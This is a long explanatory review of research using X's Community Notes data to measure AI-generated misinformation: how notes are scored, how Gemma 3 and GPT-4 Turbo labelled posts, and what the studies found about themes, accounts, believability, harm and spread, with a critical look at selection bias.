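# AI-generated misinformation on X: what Community Notes data show about its themes, sources, spread and harm

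## How Community Notes data were used to find AI-generated misinformation

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person posting it knows it is false, and disinformation is misinformation spread deliberately. Generative AI lets anyone make realistic text, pictures, voices and video within minutes, and many researchers have warned that it will make both more common and more convincing. Most have studied what such content could do to society or how people respond to it in experiments. Few have measured the AI-generated misinformation that people actually post.

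Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs of the University of Giessen in Germany used Community Notes to study AI-generated misinformation on X, formerly Twitter. Community Notes is a system in which users write short corrections to posts and other users rate them. The researchers collected posts from January 2023 to January 2025 that users had flagged as misleading through this system. They then compared AI-generated misinformation with conventional misinformation, such as real footage with a false caption or hand-edited pictures. The AI-generated posts were more often about entertainment, more positive in tone and more often from smaller accounts. They also received more reposts, likes and impressions (the number of times X displays a post). An AI model rated them somewhat less believable and less harmful.

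The study has two versions, both preprints. The first, from May 2025, covers 91,452 posts, which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo sorted into AI-generated and conventional. The revised version adds Emma Demirel as a third author and covers 82,076 posts, sorted by Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. This version dates from 2026, since it cites a paper from February of that year, and its figures are the current ones.

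Both versions sort posts based on what X users wrote about them, so who writes the notes and which ones X displays can affect the results.

### How X decides which notes to show

Community Notes contributors need an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and a clean record (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026, *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*). Newcomers can only rate notes until their rating record is good enough for them to write their own. A note submitted through X's programming interface needs a text of at most 280 characters with a link to a source, a verdict on whether the post is misleading and, if it is, tags giving the reason. Other contributors then rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. According to X's help page, X shows the note to everyone only if enough contributors "from different points of view" rate it helpful.

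Early in the pilot a note simply needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". A large group with one shared opinion can push almost anything through such a vote. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, the system's original name, described the replacement, which they had developed at Twitter. It predicts the rating that user *u* will give note *n*, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

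predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency of all raters to say "helpful", and iᵤ is how lenient this rater is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which a computer estimates from past ratings alone. When the rater and note are on the same side of the scale, the product of fᵤ and fₙ is positive and the prediction goes up. The term iₙ is the remaining approval that shared viewpoint cannot explain. In the 2022 system, a note became a Helpful note when iₙ reached 0.40.

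The fitting procedure penalises large values, and the penalty on iₙ is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms. Suppose, as an invented example, that μ and iᵤ add up to 0.5 and that raters form two camps, at +1 and −1 on the scale. If both camps unanimously rate a note helpful, only iₙ can account for the ratings, because the viewpoint term would raise the prediction for one camp and lower it for the other. In this case iₙ ends up above 0.40. If only the +1 camp rates the note, again unanimously helpful, either term could account for the ratings. The procedure relies mostly on the viewpoint term because its penalty is smaller. This leaves iₙ at about 0.08, and X does not show the note.

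In a survey experiment in December 2021, Wojcik and his colleagues found that people who saw notes chosen by this kind of method were 41% less likely to agree with a misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Democrats found the notes chosen by the new method about three percentage points more helpful than the baselines, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. X has changed many details since, but *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) describes the same principle at work and reports that the viewpoint scale closely matches the left-right divide in politics.

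Most notes do not meet this strict rule. Of the 1.6 million notes that Mohammadi and colleagues counted up to January 2025, 8.3% became Helpful and 87.7% were still waiting for more ratings. Only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever got a Helpful one. Donald Trump's post of his police mugshot in August 2023 attracted 90 notes, the most of any post, and none became Helpful. Notes can also lose Helpful status. The Columbia Journalism Review describes one that became Helpful about three hours after the post went up and lost that status within a day or so, after the post's author had asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down.

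### From a note to a label

X publishes the notes, the ratings and the scoring code. Simon Willison's *Loading Twitter Birdwatch into SQLite for analysis with Datasette* lists the columns of an early release. Each note has a timestamp, an author code, a verdict and a set of tick boxes for what is wrong with the post. The post appears only as an ID number, so researchers have to fetch its text, pictures and like counts separately. One tick box is for manipulated media, but contributors could tick it for both hand-retouched photographs and AI-generated images, so the Giessen researchers needed another way to tell the two apart.

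The analysis started with 94,343 Helpful notes on 82,076 misleading posts. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 used the text of each note to judge whether the post contained AI-generated content, answering yes or no with low, medium or high confidence. The prompt defined AI-generated content broadly, as any text, image, audio, video or other media created "with the assistance of" AI. A post counted as AI-generated if Gemma answered yes for at least one of its Helpful notes. This rule identified 6,024 posts, or about 7.3% of the total.

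In an invented example, someone posts a picture of an enormous ice dragon with the words "Carved in one night at our winter festival!" A Helpful note underneath reads: "This image is AI-generated. The festival's own photographs show no such sculpture", with a link. Gemma receives the note and returns "yes", with high confidence. Gemma then receives a second prompt containing the post's text and picture, and classifies the post by sentiment, topic (from a list of ten), believability and harmfulness. For this post, the answers might be positive, entertainment, medium and low.

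The second prompt states that fact-checkers have already found every post misleading, which could well bias the model's ratings of how believable the posts are. The model receives videos only as still frames, so it has to rate a post with a cloned voice, for example, from the text and a few images, without the audio. The researchers applied this second step to 3,000 posts in the first version and to all of them in the revised version.

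Models are poor at judging whether a picture is AI-generated, which is a reason to show the model the note instead. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested the same version of Gemma on about 21,700 images from posts with Community Notes, half of them AI-generated. From the image alone, the model caught 70% of the AI-generated images and wrongly flagged 31% of the authentic ones. In a collection where only 7% of the images are AI-generated, that would mean more than five false alarms for every correct hit. A contributor can trace a picture to its source or find the account that first posted it, and the note gives the model those findings.

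### How well the labels match human judgement

For the first version, three assistants judged 400 posts, and their answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.32. Fleiss' kappa measures how far several people agree beyond what luck would produce. If P is the share of paired judgements that match, and Pₑ is the share that would match if everyone answered at random in the same overall proportions, then

kappa = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

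A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By convention 0.32 counts as only fair.

For the revised version, the team used a different test, in which three trained coders compared pairs of posts that Gemma had given opposite labels. For the AI label, their choices matched Gemma's 92% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.85. Agreement was lowest for believability, at 83%, with a kappa of 0.64.

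Much of the rise from 0.32 to 0.85 may come from the easier task rather than from better labels. A coder who sees a single post has to decide how much suspicion is enough to call it AI-generated, and the three coders may set different thresholds. A coder who sees a pair knows that one post has the label and only has to pick the likelier one. Someone who thinks one post is 30% likely to be AI-generated and another 5% likely would answer "no" to each separately, but would easily pick the first from the pair. The standard statistical model of such choices assumes that coders' impressions of the two kinds of post follow bell curves of equal width. Under that model, 92% accuracy on pairs corresponds to about 84% accuracy on single posts when half of them are AI-generated.

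Coders could also match Gemma's labels by guessing. If Gemma had wrongly put the AI label on a conventional post, the coder would be choosing between two conventional posts and would still match the label half the time. Coders who made no other mistakes could therefore reach 92% agreement even if 16% of the AI labels were wrong.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. A kappa of 0.32 means the assistants agreed on 66% of posts if they labeled half of them AI-generated, but on 91% if they labeled only 7% AI-generated. So the first version's labels may have been better than its kappa suggests, and the two kappas are not really comparable.

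The pair test is decent evidence that Gemma labeled most of the 6,024 posts correctly. It is much weaker evidence about AI-generated posts that Gemma missed, because these would be scattered among some 76,000 others and would seldom appear in a pair. Gemma's confidence ratings do not help much either, because the researchers lost just 794 posts, about 1% of the sample, when they kept only the high-confidence labels.

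### What the label misses, and what 7.3% counts

The note on the ice dragon could have read only: "No such sculpture stood at the festival. See the official programme." It would have been just as correct and useful, but nothing in it would have led Gemma to answer "yes", and the dragon would have counted as conventional misinformation. Such notes are common. Chrysidis and colleagues sorted more than 150,000 pairs of notes and posts with images or videos, using keywords and Gemma, which in their set-up also received the media. About 40% of the notes on AI-generated images and 47% of those on AI-generated videos did not explicitly mention AI.

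The Giessen method would still catch some of these. A model can infer that an image is AI-generated from a note that mentions melted claws or a sixth finger, and a second note on the same post may name AI outright. As a rough upper limit, if Gemma had missed 40% of the AI-generated posts, their true number would be about 10,000, or 12% of the sample.

Notes can also be wrong because a contributor mistook a real photograph for a fake. Contributors increasingly cite chatbot answers as evidence, most often from Grok, the model built into X. In the same image test, Grok 4.1 Fast flagged 21% of the authentic pictures as AI-generated. The requirement for agreement across viewpoints is a safeguard against partisanship. It should stop some of these notes, but not those with errors that both sides find plausible. The sample predates February 2026, when Grok began drafting notes for contributors to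 refine, according to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026).

A larger limitation is that the data include only posts that received a Helpful note. The 7.3% is therefore the AI-generated share of those misleading posts. It doesn't measure how much of the content on X is AI-generated, because many AI pictures mislead nobody and receive no note. It also doesn't measure the AI-generated share of all misleading posts, because AI-generated posts are more likely to receive a Helpful note. Chrysidis and his colleagues found that 36.2% of AI-generated videos received a note that reached a verdict, compared with 29.5% of real videos with a false caption, and the verdict was more often "helpful" for the AI-generated videos. The gap was small for images. This selection raises the 7.3%, while notes that never mention AI lower it, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.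 Selection also makes it harder to measure how far the posts spread, since people are more likely to write notes on posts that many users have seen.

Political posts, by contrast, are more likely to be missing from the sample. Mohammadi and her colleagues cite research showing that the more polarising a subject is, the less likely an accurate note on it is to become Helpful. An AI-generated picture of a candidate could therefore collect several correct notes and still be left out, while the ice dragon is easily included.

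The summary table in the first version of the Giessen study gives the share of AI-generated posts as 12%, but the averages in the table are consistent only with a share of about 5%. Replacing the model and revising the sample therefore raised the estimate from about 5% to 7.3% for the same two years. Chrysidis and his colleagues, who included notes that never became Helpful and excluded posts without media, found shares of 16.3% for images and 12.8% for videos. Their data also run a year longer, to January 2026, and include the jump in notes on AI-generated videos that followed the release of the video generators Sora 2 and Veo 3.1.

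## What the AI-generated posts were about, who posted them and how harmful they were rated

### Themes and tone

Politics was the most common theme of the AI-generated posts in the Giessen study. In the revised version, Gemma 3 put 38.78% of the 6,024 AI-generated posts under politics and 18.73% under entertainment. In the abstract, the researchers describe AI-generated misinformation as more often about entertainment than other misinformation. Entertainment's share of the conventional posts was about half as large.

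| Theme | AI-generated posts | Conventional posts | AI-generated share of all posts on the theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 38.78% (about 2,340) | 46.94% (about 35,700) | 6.1% |
| Entertainment | 18.73% (about 1,130) | 9.89% (about 7,520) | 13.0% |
| Health | 3.80% (about 230) | 11.22% (about 8,530) | 2.6% |

A misleading post about entertainment was roughly twice as likely to be AI-generated as a political one, and five times as likely as one about health.

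The low figure for health may come partly from the labelling method, which misses many AI-generated posts whose notes don't mention AI. A false claim about a vaccine can be made in text alone, and contributors usually can't tell when a chatbot wrote the text. The same applies to text-only political posts. The AI-generated group probably consists mostly of pictures, videos and cloned voices, even though the study's definition includes text.

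Requiring a Helpful note probably also makes politics underrepresented in both groups, because notes on polarising subjects seldom become Helpful. The effect may be stronger among the conventional posts, because people on the left and the right can agree that a picture is AI-generated more easily than they can agree on a note about a misleading immigration statistic. If so, the true gap in politics is wider than eight percentage points, but this is conjecture.

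Other ways of collecting misinformation produce a different mix of themes. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (Pilarski, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2023) compared notes from the 2021–22 pilot with replies in which Twitter users linked to a professional fact-check. A larger share of the notes dealt with entertainment, health and disasters, while a larger share of the replies dealt with politics, business and science. Only 0.9% of the tweets appeared in both collections. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) found politics in 63.4% of 112 items that the charity Full Fact checked for possible AI involvement, though an item could have several themes. The 38.78% is best read as the share of political posts among those that note writers noticed and raters agreed on.

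The AI-generated posts were also less negative in tone. Each post was scored −1 (negative), 0 (neutral) or +1 (positive), and the mean was −0.482 for AI-generated posts and −0.622 for conventional ones. Calculated from the means and standard deviations, about 61% of the AI-generated posts were negative, 27% neutral and 12% positive, compared with about 72%, 18% and 10% of conventional posts. Most of the difference is therefore in the shares of negative and neutral posts, and positive posts were uncommon in both groups.

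Even this difference depends on the tool used to measure sentiment. In the first version, GPT-4 Turbo rated the text and pictures of 3,000 posts and found the AI-generated ones less negative. But a second model, which reads only text, scored all 91,452 posts and rated the AI-generated ones very slightly lower, at 0.01 against 0.05 for the others. One explanation is that the more positive tone comes from the pictures.

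### An earlier count by hand

For *The spread of synthetic media on X*, Corsi, Marino and Wong (2024) did by hand much of what the Giessen researchers left to a model. They searched the Community Notes from December 2022 to September 2023 for phrases such as "deepfake" and "synthetic image" and found 682 posts. They looked at each post and dropped 89 that were no longer online, 13 whose media turned out not to be AI-generated and a few others, which left about 560 (the article gives both 556 and 566). They noted whether each post was political and whether it contained an image or a video. On a test sample of 30 posts, the three researchers' judgements of political content had a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure of agreement similar to kappa) of 0.89.

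Corsi and his co-authors classified 40.7% of the posts as political, which is close to Gemma's 38.78%, but the two figures do not measure quite the same thing. Their rule covered any post that referred, even implicitly, to a politician, government, party or political issue. Gemma had to choose one main topic from a list that included satire, so a joke picture of a president could have been classified as satire instead. The article gives the non-political share as 59.3% in its results section but 77% in its discussion section. The second figure looks like a slip, since 77% is also the article's figure for images among viral posts.

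Images made up 76.4% of the collection and videos the rest. Political content accounted for 58.2% of the videos, which implies that about 35% of the images were political. The most viewed images included one of Elon Musk in a puffer jacket (77 million views) and one of an imaginary Netflix restaurant (69 million). A deepfake of Joe Biden announcing a military draft to send troops to Ukraine and Taiwan was among the most viewed political videos. Political videos were only about 14% of the collection, but Corsi and colleagues found them the most worrying part because many worked as believable propaganda.

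The study counted a post as viral if its ratio of views to followers was at least ten times the median. Of the viral posts, 64% were non-political and 77% were images, compared with 59.3% and 76.4% of all posts. A non-political post was therefore about 1.2 times as likely to go viral as a political one, and images had almost no advantage over videos, although the article presents both non-political posts and images as significantly more likely to go viral. Median views were higher for political posts and for videos.

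The balance between images and videos has changed since 2023. The data of Chrysidis and colleagues, which run to January 2026, include about 11,000 notes on AI-generated images and 11,000 on AI-generated videos. Real media with false captions were mostly video. The Giessen sample ends in January 2025, before OpenAI made GPT-4o's image generation free and before the latest video generators came out, so its themes come from a period when AI-generated posts were more often still images. If videos are still the more political format, the political share may have risen since then, although the new generators also make non-political videos easy to produce.

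### How small the "smaller accounts" were

In the revised version, AI-generated posts came from accounts with a mean of 596,041 followers, which is still a large following, compared with 881,884 for conventional posts. The text of the first version reversed its follower figures for the two groups, contradicting its own table and abstract.

The mean is also a poor guide to follower counts because a few celebrities can dominate it, so medians would be far more informative. The standard deviation for the AI-generated posts was 6.1 million followers, ten times the mean. Nine more AI-generated posts from an account with 200 million followers would have given the AI-generated group the higher mean. Posts are not independent when the same large accounts appear repeatedly. If they were all independent, the gap of about 286,000 followers would be more than three times its standard error, and so unlikely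 to be chance.

The accounts differed more in age than in follower count. Those behind AI-generated posts were 6.9 years old on average and the others 8.3, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap in followers was only about 4% of a standard deviation, so "newer accounts" is a safer summary than "smaller accounts". The accounts behind AI-generated posts had also published less (about 55,000 posts against 73,000) and followed slightly more people.

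Both means are so high partly because contributors tend to write notes on tweets from prominent accounts. Pilarski and colleagues found a mean follower count of 3.39 million for tweets with notes and 0.68 million for tweets that users had fact-checked in replies. A fake picture posted by someone with 300 followers will rarely attract a note, let alone enough ratings for that note to be marked Helpful. "Smaller" therefore means smaller among accounts prominent enough to enter the data. In the first version, the researchers concluded that smaller accounts are "disproportionately responsible" for spreading AI-generated misinformation, but a difference between two means is not enough to support that conclusion.

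Verification rates are harder to compare. In the revised version, 4.3% of the AI-generated posts and 8.1% of the conventional ones came from verified accounts, whereas Corsi and colleagues found that 57% of the users in their collection had a verification tick. They counted ticks of every colour, including those X sells. The Giessen figures must be based on a narrower definition, perhaps one that excludes paid ticks.

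### Political leaning

The researchers also had a partisanship score for the accounts behind about a third of the posts. The method comes from *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter* (2022), in which Mosleh and Rand compiled a list of 816 public figures and organisations with at least three statements checked by the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each Democrat on the list counts as −1 and each Republican as +1, and a user's score is the average for those they follow. For example, an account that follows three Republicans and one Democrat scores 0.5.

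The mean score was 0.274 for AI-generated posts and 0.192 for conventional ones, which means that about 64% and 60% of the politicians the accounts follow are Republicans. This is better described as a slight additional lean towards Republicans than as a higher level of partisanship, the researchers' description in the abstract, because the score measures which side an account leans to. An account that follows only Democrats is as partisan as an account can be, but it scores −1 and pulls the average down.

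The result is also limited to accounts that follow American politics. Mosleh and Rand found that their score correlates strongly (0.86) with an established measure of ideology, so it seems to work for the users they studied. However, Community Notes covers posts from around the world. A Brazilian account that follows only Donald Trump from the list gets the maximum Republican score, and a German account that follows no one on the list gets no score.

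The same list yields a misinformation-exposure score from 0 to 1, based on how often PolitiFact had found the followed figures' statements false. The mean scores were 0.595 and 0.584, a difference of about 7% of a standard deviation. In the first version, the difference was not statistically significant. It also isn't really a separate finding, because Mosleh and Rand showed that conservative accounts tend to have higher exposure scores.

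### Believability and harmfulness

Gemma rated 76.83% of the AI-generated posts low in believability, compared with 61.50% of the conventional ones. It rated 38.13% of the AI-generated posts low in harmfulness, compared with 27.61% of the conventional ones. These differences are fairly large, but nearly the same share of each group was rated high on each scale. Gemma still rated about 62% of the AI-generated posts medium or high in harmfulness.

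In the first version, GPT-4 Turbo had rated 3,000 posts using practically the same instructions:

| Model and posts | Low believability | High believability | Low harmfulness | High harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, AI-generated | 32% | 45% | 66% | 10% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, conventional | 30% | 42% | 62% | 11% |
| Gemma 3, AI-generated | 76.8% | 6.3% | 38.1% | 4.7% |
| Gemma 3, conventional | 61.5% | 5.9% | 27.6% | 5.5% |

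Gemma rated the AI-generated posts as much less believable than GPT-4 Turbo did, but more harmful. The share rated highly believable fell from 45% with GPT-4 Turbo to about 6% with Gemma, and the share rated low in harmfulness fell from 66% to 38%. The two samples differ somewhat, but a change this large in both groups most likely comes from the change of model.

The direction of the difference was more consistent. Both models put a larger share of AI-generated posts than of other posts in the lowest category for believability and for harmfulness. The harmfulness pattern is consistent, though small in the first version. The believability pattern is less certain, because GPT-4 Turbo also gave a larger share of AI-generated posts the highest rating, leaving hardly any difference overall. The claim that AI-generated posts are less believable therefore rests mainly on Gemma's ratings. The first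 version's summary table also lists AI-generated posts as more believable and more harmful than the rest, which contradicts the percentages in its text.

When the three human coders checked the revised version by comparing pairs of posts, they agreed with Gemma's ratings 98% of the time about which post was more harmful and 83% of the time about which was more believable. This supports Gemma's ordering of the posts, particularly for harm. The comparisons don't establish where "low" should end and "medium" begin, because a coder who picks the more believable of two posts may find both of them convincing, or neither.

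In the early years of Community Notes, contributors had to indicate whether a misleading tweet was easily believable and whether it might cause considerable harm. Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2023), in *Believability and Harmfulness Shape the Virality of Misleading Social Media Posts*, analysed 13,732 such tweets from January 2021 to February 2022. Contributors had judged 94.2% of them believable and 74.6% harmful. But these contributors had chosen to write corrections, and they may have done so because they expected the tweets to fool others. When seven outsiders rated how believable 150 of the tweets were on a five-point scale, those that contributors had called believable averaged 3.61 and the others 3.25, so the contributors' verdicts only weakly distinguished more believable tweets from less believable ones.

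Unlike someone scrolling through X, both models had been told that every post was misleading before they judged how convincing it was. If this lowered all the ratings equally, the comparison between the groups would still be valid, but it may well have lowered them more for AI-generated posts. A model given this warning can find visible flaws in an AI-generated picture, such as melted fingers or impossible architecture, while real footage of a riot captioned with the wrong city has no such flaws. Gemma can recognise many AI-generated images on sight, so it may have given "low" ratings to some pictures that a person glancing at a phone might have believed.

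The harmfulness rating is also hypothetical because the instructions define it as a post's potential to cause real-world damage, "especially when people believe and act on the misinformation". A fake cure that nobody believed could therefore rate higher than a fake celebrity photograph that millions believed. The mix of themes probably explains some of the gap between the groups, since the AI-generated posts had less health misinformation and more entertainment. The researchers did not ask users who saw the posts whether they believed them, or trace what anyone did afterwards.

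## Whether AI-generated misinformation spreads further

Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, measured spread by counting reposts, likes and impressions. In the paper's revised version, the AI-generated posts averaged more of all three. The last column shows the gap that remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the posts.

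| Measure | Mean, AI-generated posts | Mean, conventional posts | Raw gap | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impressions | 2,802,440 | 1,998,999 | 40.19% | about 12% |
| Reposts | 1,621 | 1,387 | 16.90% | about 16% |
| Likes | 14,320 | 9,688 | 47.82% | about 19% |

Every post in both groups was misleading and had a Helpful note, so the gaps between the groups show how AI-generated misinformation compares with other misinformation, not whether it spreads further than true posts.

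The gaps are also small compared with the variation within each group. The standard deviation of reposts was about 3,200 in both groups, so a gap of 234 reposts is about 7% of a standard deviation. Knowing that a misleading post was AI-generated therefore barely helps predict how many reposts it got.

### Adjusting for theme, tone and account

The AI-generated posts differed from the others in theme, tone and the accounts behind them, all of which can affect how far a post spreads. To adjust for these differences, the researchers used a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary widely. The simplest model for counts would have fit the data badly because it assumes that the variance equals the mean, and here the mean number of reposts was 1,404 while the variance was more than 10 million.

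For reposts, the equation has this form:

log(expected reposts) = β₀ + β₁ × AI + controls + month

AI is 1 for an AI-generated post and 0 for a conventional one. The controls are the post's sentiment, believability, harmfulness, theme and type of media, and the account's followers, followed accounts, age and verification status. The month term accounts for changes on X over time and for the extra time older posts have had to collect reposts. β₁ is the difference between an AI-generated post and a conventional one that match on everything else in the equation.

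Because the left side is a logarithm, adding β₁ to it multiplies the expected count by e^β₁. The estimate for reposts was 0.148, and e^0.148 is about 1.16. If the model predicts 1,000 reposts for a conventional post, it predicts about 1,160 for a matching AI-generated one. By the same calculation, the estimates for likes (0.176) and impressions (0.116) correspond to about 19% more likes and 12% more impressions.

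Theme partly explains why the gaps in likes and impressions shrank so much. With the other variables held constant, entertainment posts received about twice as many likes as political posts and two and a half times as many impressions, but slightly fewer reposts. The AI-generated group had more entertainment and less politics, which raised its average likes and impressions but had little effect on its reposts.

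The result had the same direction in two checks. When the researchers kept only posts Gemma 3 had labelled with high confidence, the gaps were 16% for reposts, 19% for likes and 10% for impressions. When they added the contributors' tick box for manipulated media as another control, the gaps rose to 20%, 24% and 20%. The first version found gaps of 11%, 34% and 10%, using GPT-4 Turbo's labels and fewer controls. Its main model left out theme and sentiment, which may be why its gap in likes was much larger.

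The control for followers looks too weak. In the model, an increase of one standard deviation, about 7 million followers, raises expected reposts by about 24%. If the follower counts were not log-transformed, as the published equation suggests, the model would predict only 1.5% more reposts for an account with 500,000 followers than for one with 1,000. That difference is implausibly small, and it means the model treats almost all accounts as the same size. If AI-generated posts tend to come from smaller accounts, a better control would probably widen the gap.

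### A second dataset

Chrysidis and colleagues also found that AI-generated posts drew more attention in their dataset, CONVEX. They started with 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 in which contributors called a post misleading, and kept those containing words such as "photo" or "footage". After excluding posts they could no longer retrieve, they had 66,135 note-post pairs with images and 86,131 with videos.

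Chrysidis and colleagues sorted the pairs into real media with a false caption, edited media and AI-generated media. They labeled a pair by phrases such as "deepfake" if its note contained any, and also used Gemma 3 to label every pair. Where the two labels differed, they ran Gemma again and took the majority label. According to their supplement, the phrases matched only about a quarter of the pairs, so most labels come from Gemma alone. When the researchers checked labels by hand, they agreed with 91% of those for AI-generated images and 87% of those for AI-generated videos.

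Falsely captioned media remained the most common type throughout, while the number of notes on edited media stayed fairly stable. Notes on AI-generated media kept rising, and the recent growth was fastest for videos. A simple count of popular posts would therefore have shown more AI-generated ones over time even if each was no more popular than before. To allow for this, Chrysidis and his colleagues calculated a "virality share" for each month:

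virality share = (type's share of viral posts) / (type's share of all posts)

A post counted as viral if its combined reposts, likes and replies put it in the top 1% for that month, with images and videos ranked separately. On average, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among all posts, and AI-generated videos were 1.25 times as common. The ratios were 1.02 for edited images and 1.13 for edited videos, and 0.91 for falsely captioned images and 0.97 for falsely captioned videos.

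AI-generated images made up about 16% of the image pairs, so a value of 1.56 would mean they made up about 25% of the viral ones. The top 1% contains only about 20 images in an average month, so a few popular posts can change a monthly value a lot. Still, AI-generated media scored above 1 in most months. The virality share doesn't adjust for theme or account size, so it is more comparable to the raw gaps in the Giessen study than to the adjusted ones.

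"Viral" in CONVEX mostly means heavily liked. The posts in the Giessen sample averaged about seven likes for every repost, and a total that adds the two together depends mainly on the likes. Chrysidis and his colleagues also compared the kinds of attention directly:

engagement index = z(reposts) + z(replies) − 2 × z(likes)

Each z is the number of standard deviations a post was above or below the month's average, on a logarithmic scale. A post with average reposts and replies but unusually many likes gets a negative score. AI-generated posts scored lower than falsely captioned ones, so more of their attention came through likes and less through replies and reposts.

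The Giessen averages show a similar pattern. X displayed the AI-generated posts more often, but they received fewer reposts per thousand impressions (about 0.58, compared with about 0.69 for conventional posts). After adjustment, the gaps in reposts (16%) and impressions (12%) are close, so the number of reposts per impression is nearly the same for both groups.

### How selection could create the gap

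Neither dataset includes posts that never received a note, so they could show a gap in spread where none exists. Suppose users publish 1,000 conventional and 1,000 AI-generated misleading posts, and in each group 100 posts get 1 million views and 900 get 10,000. Contributors write notes on half of the posts with 1 million views in both groups, but on 5% of the less-viewed conventional posts and only 2% of the less-viewed AI-generated ones.

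| | Conventional | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Large posts with a note | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Small posts with a note | 45 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Mean views, all posts | 109,000 | 109,000 |
| Mean views, posts with a note | about 531,000 | about 738,000 |

Among posts with notes, the AI-generated ones average 39% more views than the others, almost exactly the raw gap in impressions that the Giessen researchers found. A regression on these posts wouldn't remove the gap, because the posts with few views that are missing from this sample could have the same themes and come from the same kinds of account as those included.

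The bias can also lower the AI-generated average relative to the conventional one. If contributors had written notes on 8% of the small AI-generated posts, the AI-generated average would have been 22% below the conventional average. The direction of the bias depends on whether contributors overlook small AI-generated posts more or less often than other small posts, which nobody has measured.

Contributors favour posts that many people have seen. *Supply vs. Demand in Community-Based Fact-Checking on Social Media* (Pilarski and Pröllochs, 2026) reports that posts addressed by notes from June 2024 to May 2025 averaged 2.24 million views. Other users have been able to request notes since June 2024, and the posts they asked about averaged 4.76 million views. The most successful note writers see the popular requests and respond to them faster, which shifts notes further towards widely seen posts.

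Whether contributors write a note also depends on the subject of the post. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, looked at 98,685 posts for which at least five users had requested a note. Contributors were more likely to write one if the post was about entertainment and less likely if it was about politics. AI-generated posts have a different mix of themes from other posts, so contributors probably don't find them at exactly the same rate.

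Evidence on timing gives some support to the idea that contributors overlook many AI-generated posts until they become popular. In CONVEX, the median time to a first note was 11.3 hours for AI-generated videos and 9.1 hours for falsely captioned ones. For images, it was 11.7 and 9.4 hours.

Raters agreed more about AI-generated videos, which could have the opposite effect. These videos needed an average of 1.26 notes before one got a verdict, compared with 1.41 for falsely captioned videos, and raters judged 81.4% of the notes on them helpful, compared with 71.1%. Small posts attract few raters, so easier agreement could bring more small AI-generated posts into a sample limited to posts with a Helpful note.

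CONVEX includes posts whose notes never became Helpful, so X's rule for displaying notes can't be the only reason AI-generated posts looked more viral in CONVEX. But contributors had to write a note on every post in it, so the gap could still arise from how they choose what to check.

The most convincing fakes may be missing from both AI-generated groups. In the image test by Chrysidis and his colleagues, AI models recognised a smaller share of the newer AI-generated pictures. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the share detected fell from 82% to 62% for Gemma 3 and from 75% to 39% for RINE, a specialised detector. The rate of false alarms stayed fairly stable, so newer images are probably harder to recognise. Contributors who rely on such tools may have the same difficulty. If so, the images they catch are increasingly those with obvious flaws or a traceable source, and the data provide little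 evidence of how far the best fakes spread.

### Whether slower notes explain the gap

The two-hour delay could also directly increase the spread of AI-generated posts, because people share a post less once they can see a note on it. In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) matched posts that had a visible note with similar posts that had none, and compared how reposting changed after the note appeared. The notes cut later reposts by 61.2%. A separate analysis of posts from spring 2023, *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, found that notes reduced reposts by 46.1% and likes by 44.1%.

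Most notes come too late to prevent much of a post's spread. In data from Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, the median Helpful note appeared 18.1 hours after the post, but posts received half of the reposts from their first 36 hours within about six hours. The notes therefore reduced total reposts by only 14.9% on average.

For the same reason, an extra two hours before a note appears can explain only a small part of the gap. If the rate of reposting halves every six hours, a note that appears after 18.1 hours prevents about 7.6% of a post's reposts, and one that appears 2.2 hours later prevents about 5.9%. The post with the later note then gets about 2% more reposts, while the gap to be explained is 16%. The real effect may be smaller still, since notes on AI-generated videos get a verdict more easily once written.

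Deleted posts also leave a gap in the data. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues found that a visible note raised the odds of the author deleting the post by 94.3%. Pilarski and Pröllochs could not retrieve the posts behind 17% of the notes in their sample, because the author had deleted or hidden the post or X had suspended the account. If AI-generated misinformation is deleted more or less quickly than other misinformation, comparing the surviving posts gives a distorted result, and the direction of that distortion is also unknown.

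*When GenAI Meets Fake News* (Chauhan, Hong and Vazhaeparambil, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using 5,660 posts from five Reddit communities instead of Community Notes, but its results are mixed. Misinformation without AI-generated images averaged more upvotes than misinformation with them (35,567 against 22,991). However, groups of posts sharing the same image were much larger for misinformation with AI-generated images, averaging 27 posts against 2.6. This is weak evidence in either direction, because classifiers assigned the labels, the misinformation classifier matched human judgement on only about 80% of the post titles in a manual check, and one of the five communities was devoted to deepfakes.

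### Persuasion, amusement or novelty

Even if some of the 16% is real, Drolsbach and Pröllochs' revised results make it hard to accept that AI-generated misinformation spreads further because people believe it. This counts against their claim in the first version that its virality "points to underlying persuasive properties" that existing categories may not capture, at least if "persuasive" means believable. Gemma rated the AI-generated posts as less believable than the others. In the regression, with other variables held equal, posts of medium believability received 11% fewer reposts and 22% fewer likes than posts of low believability, and highly believable posts received about as many reposts as the least believable ones.

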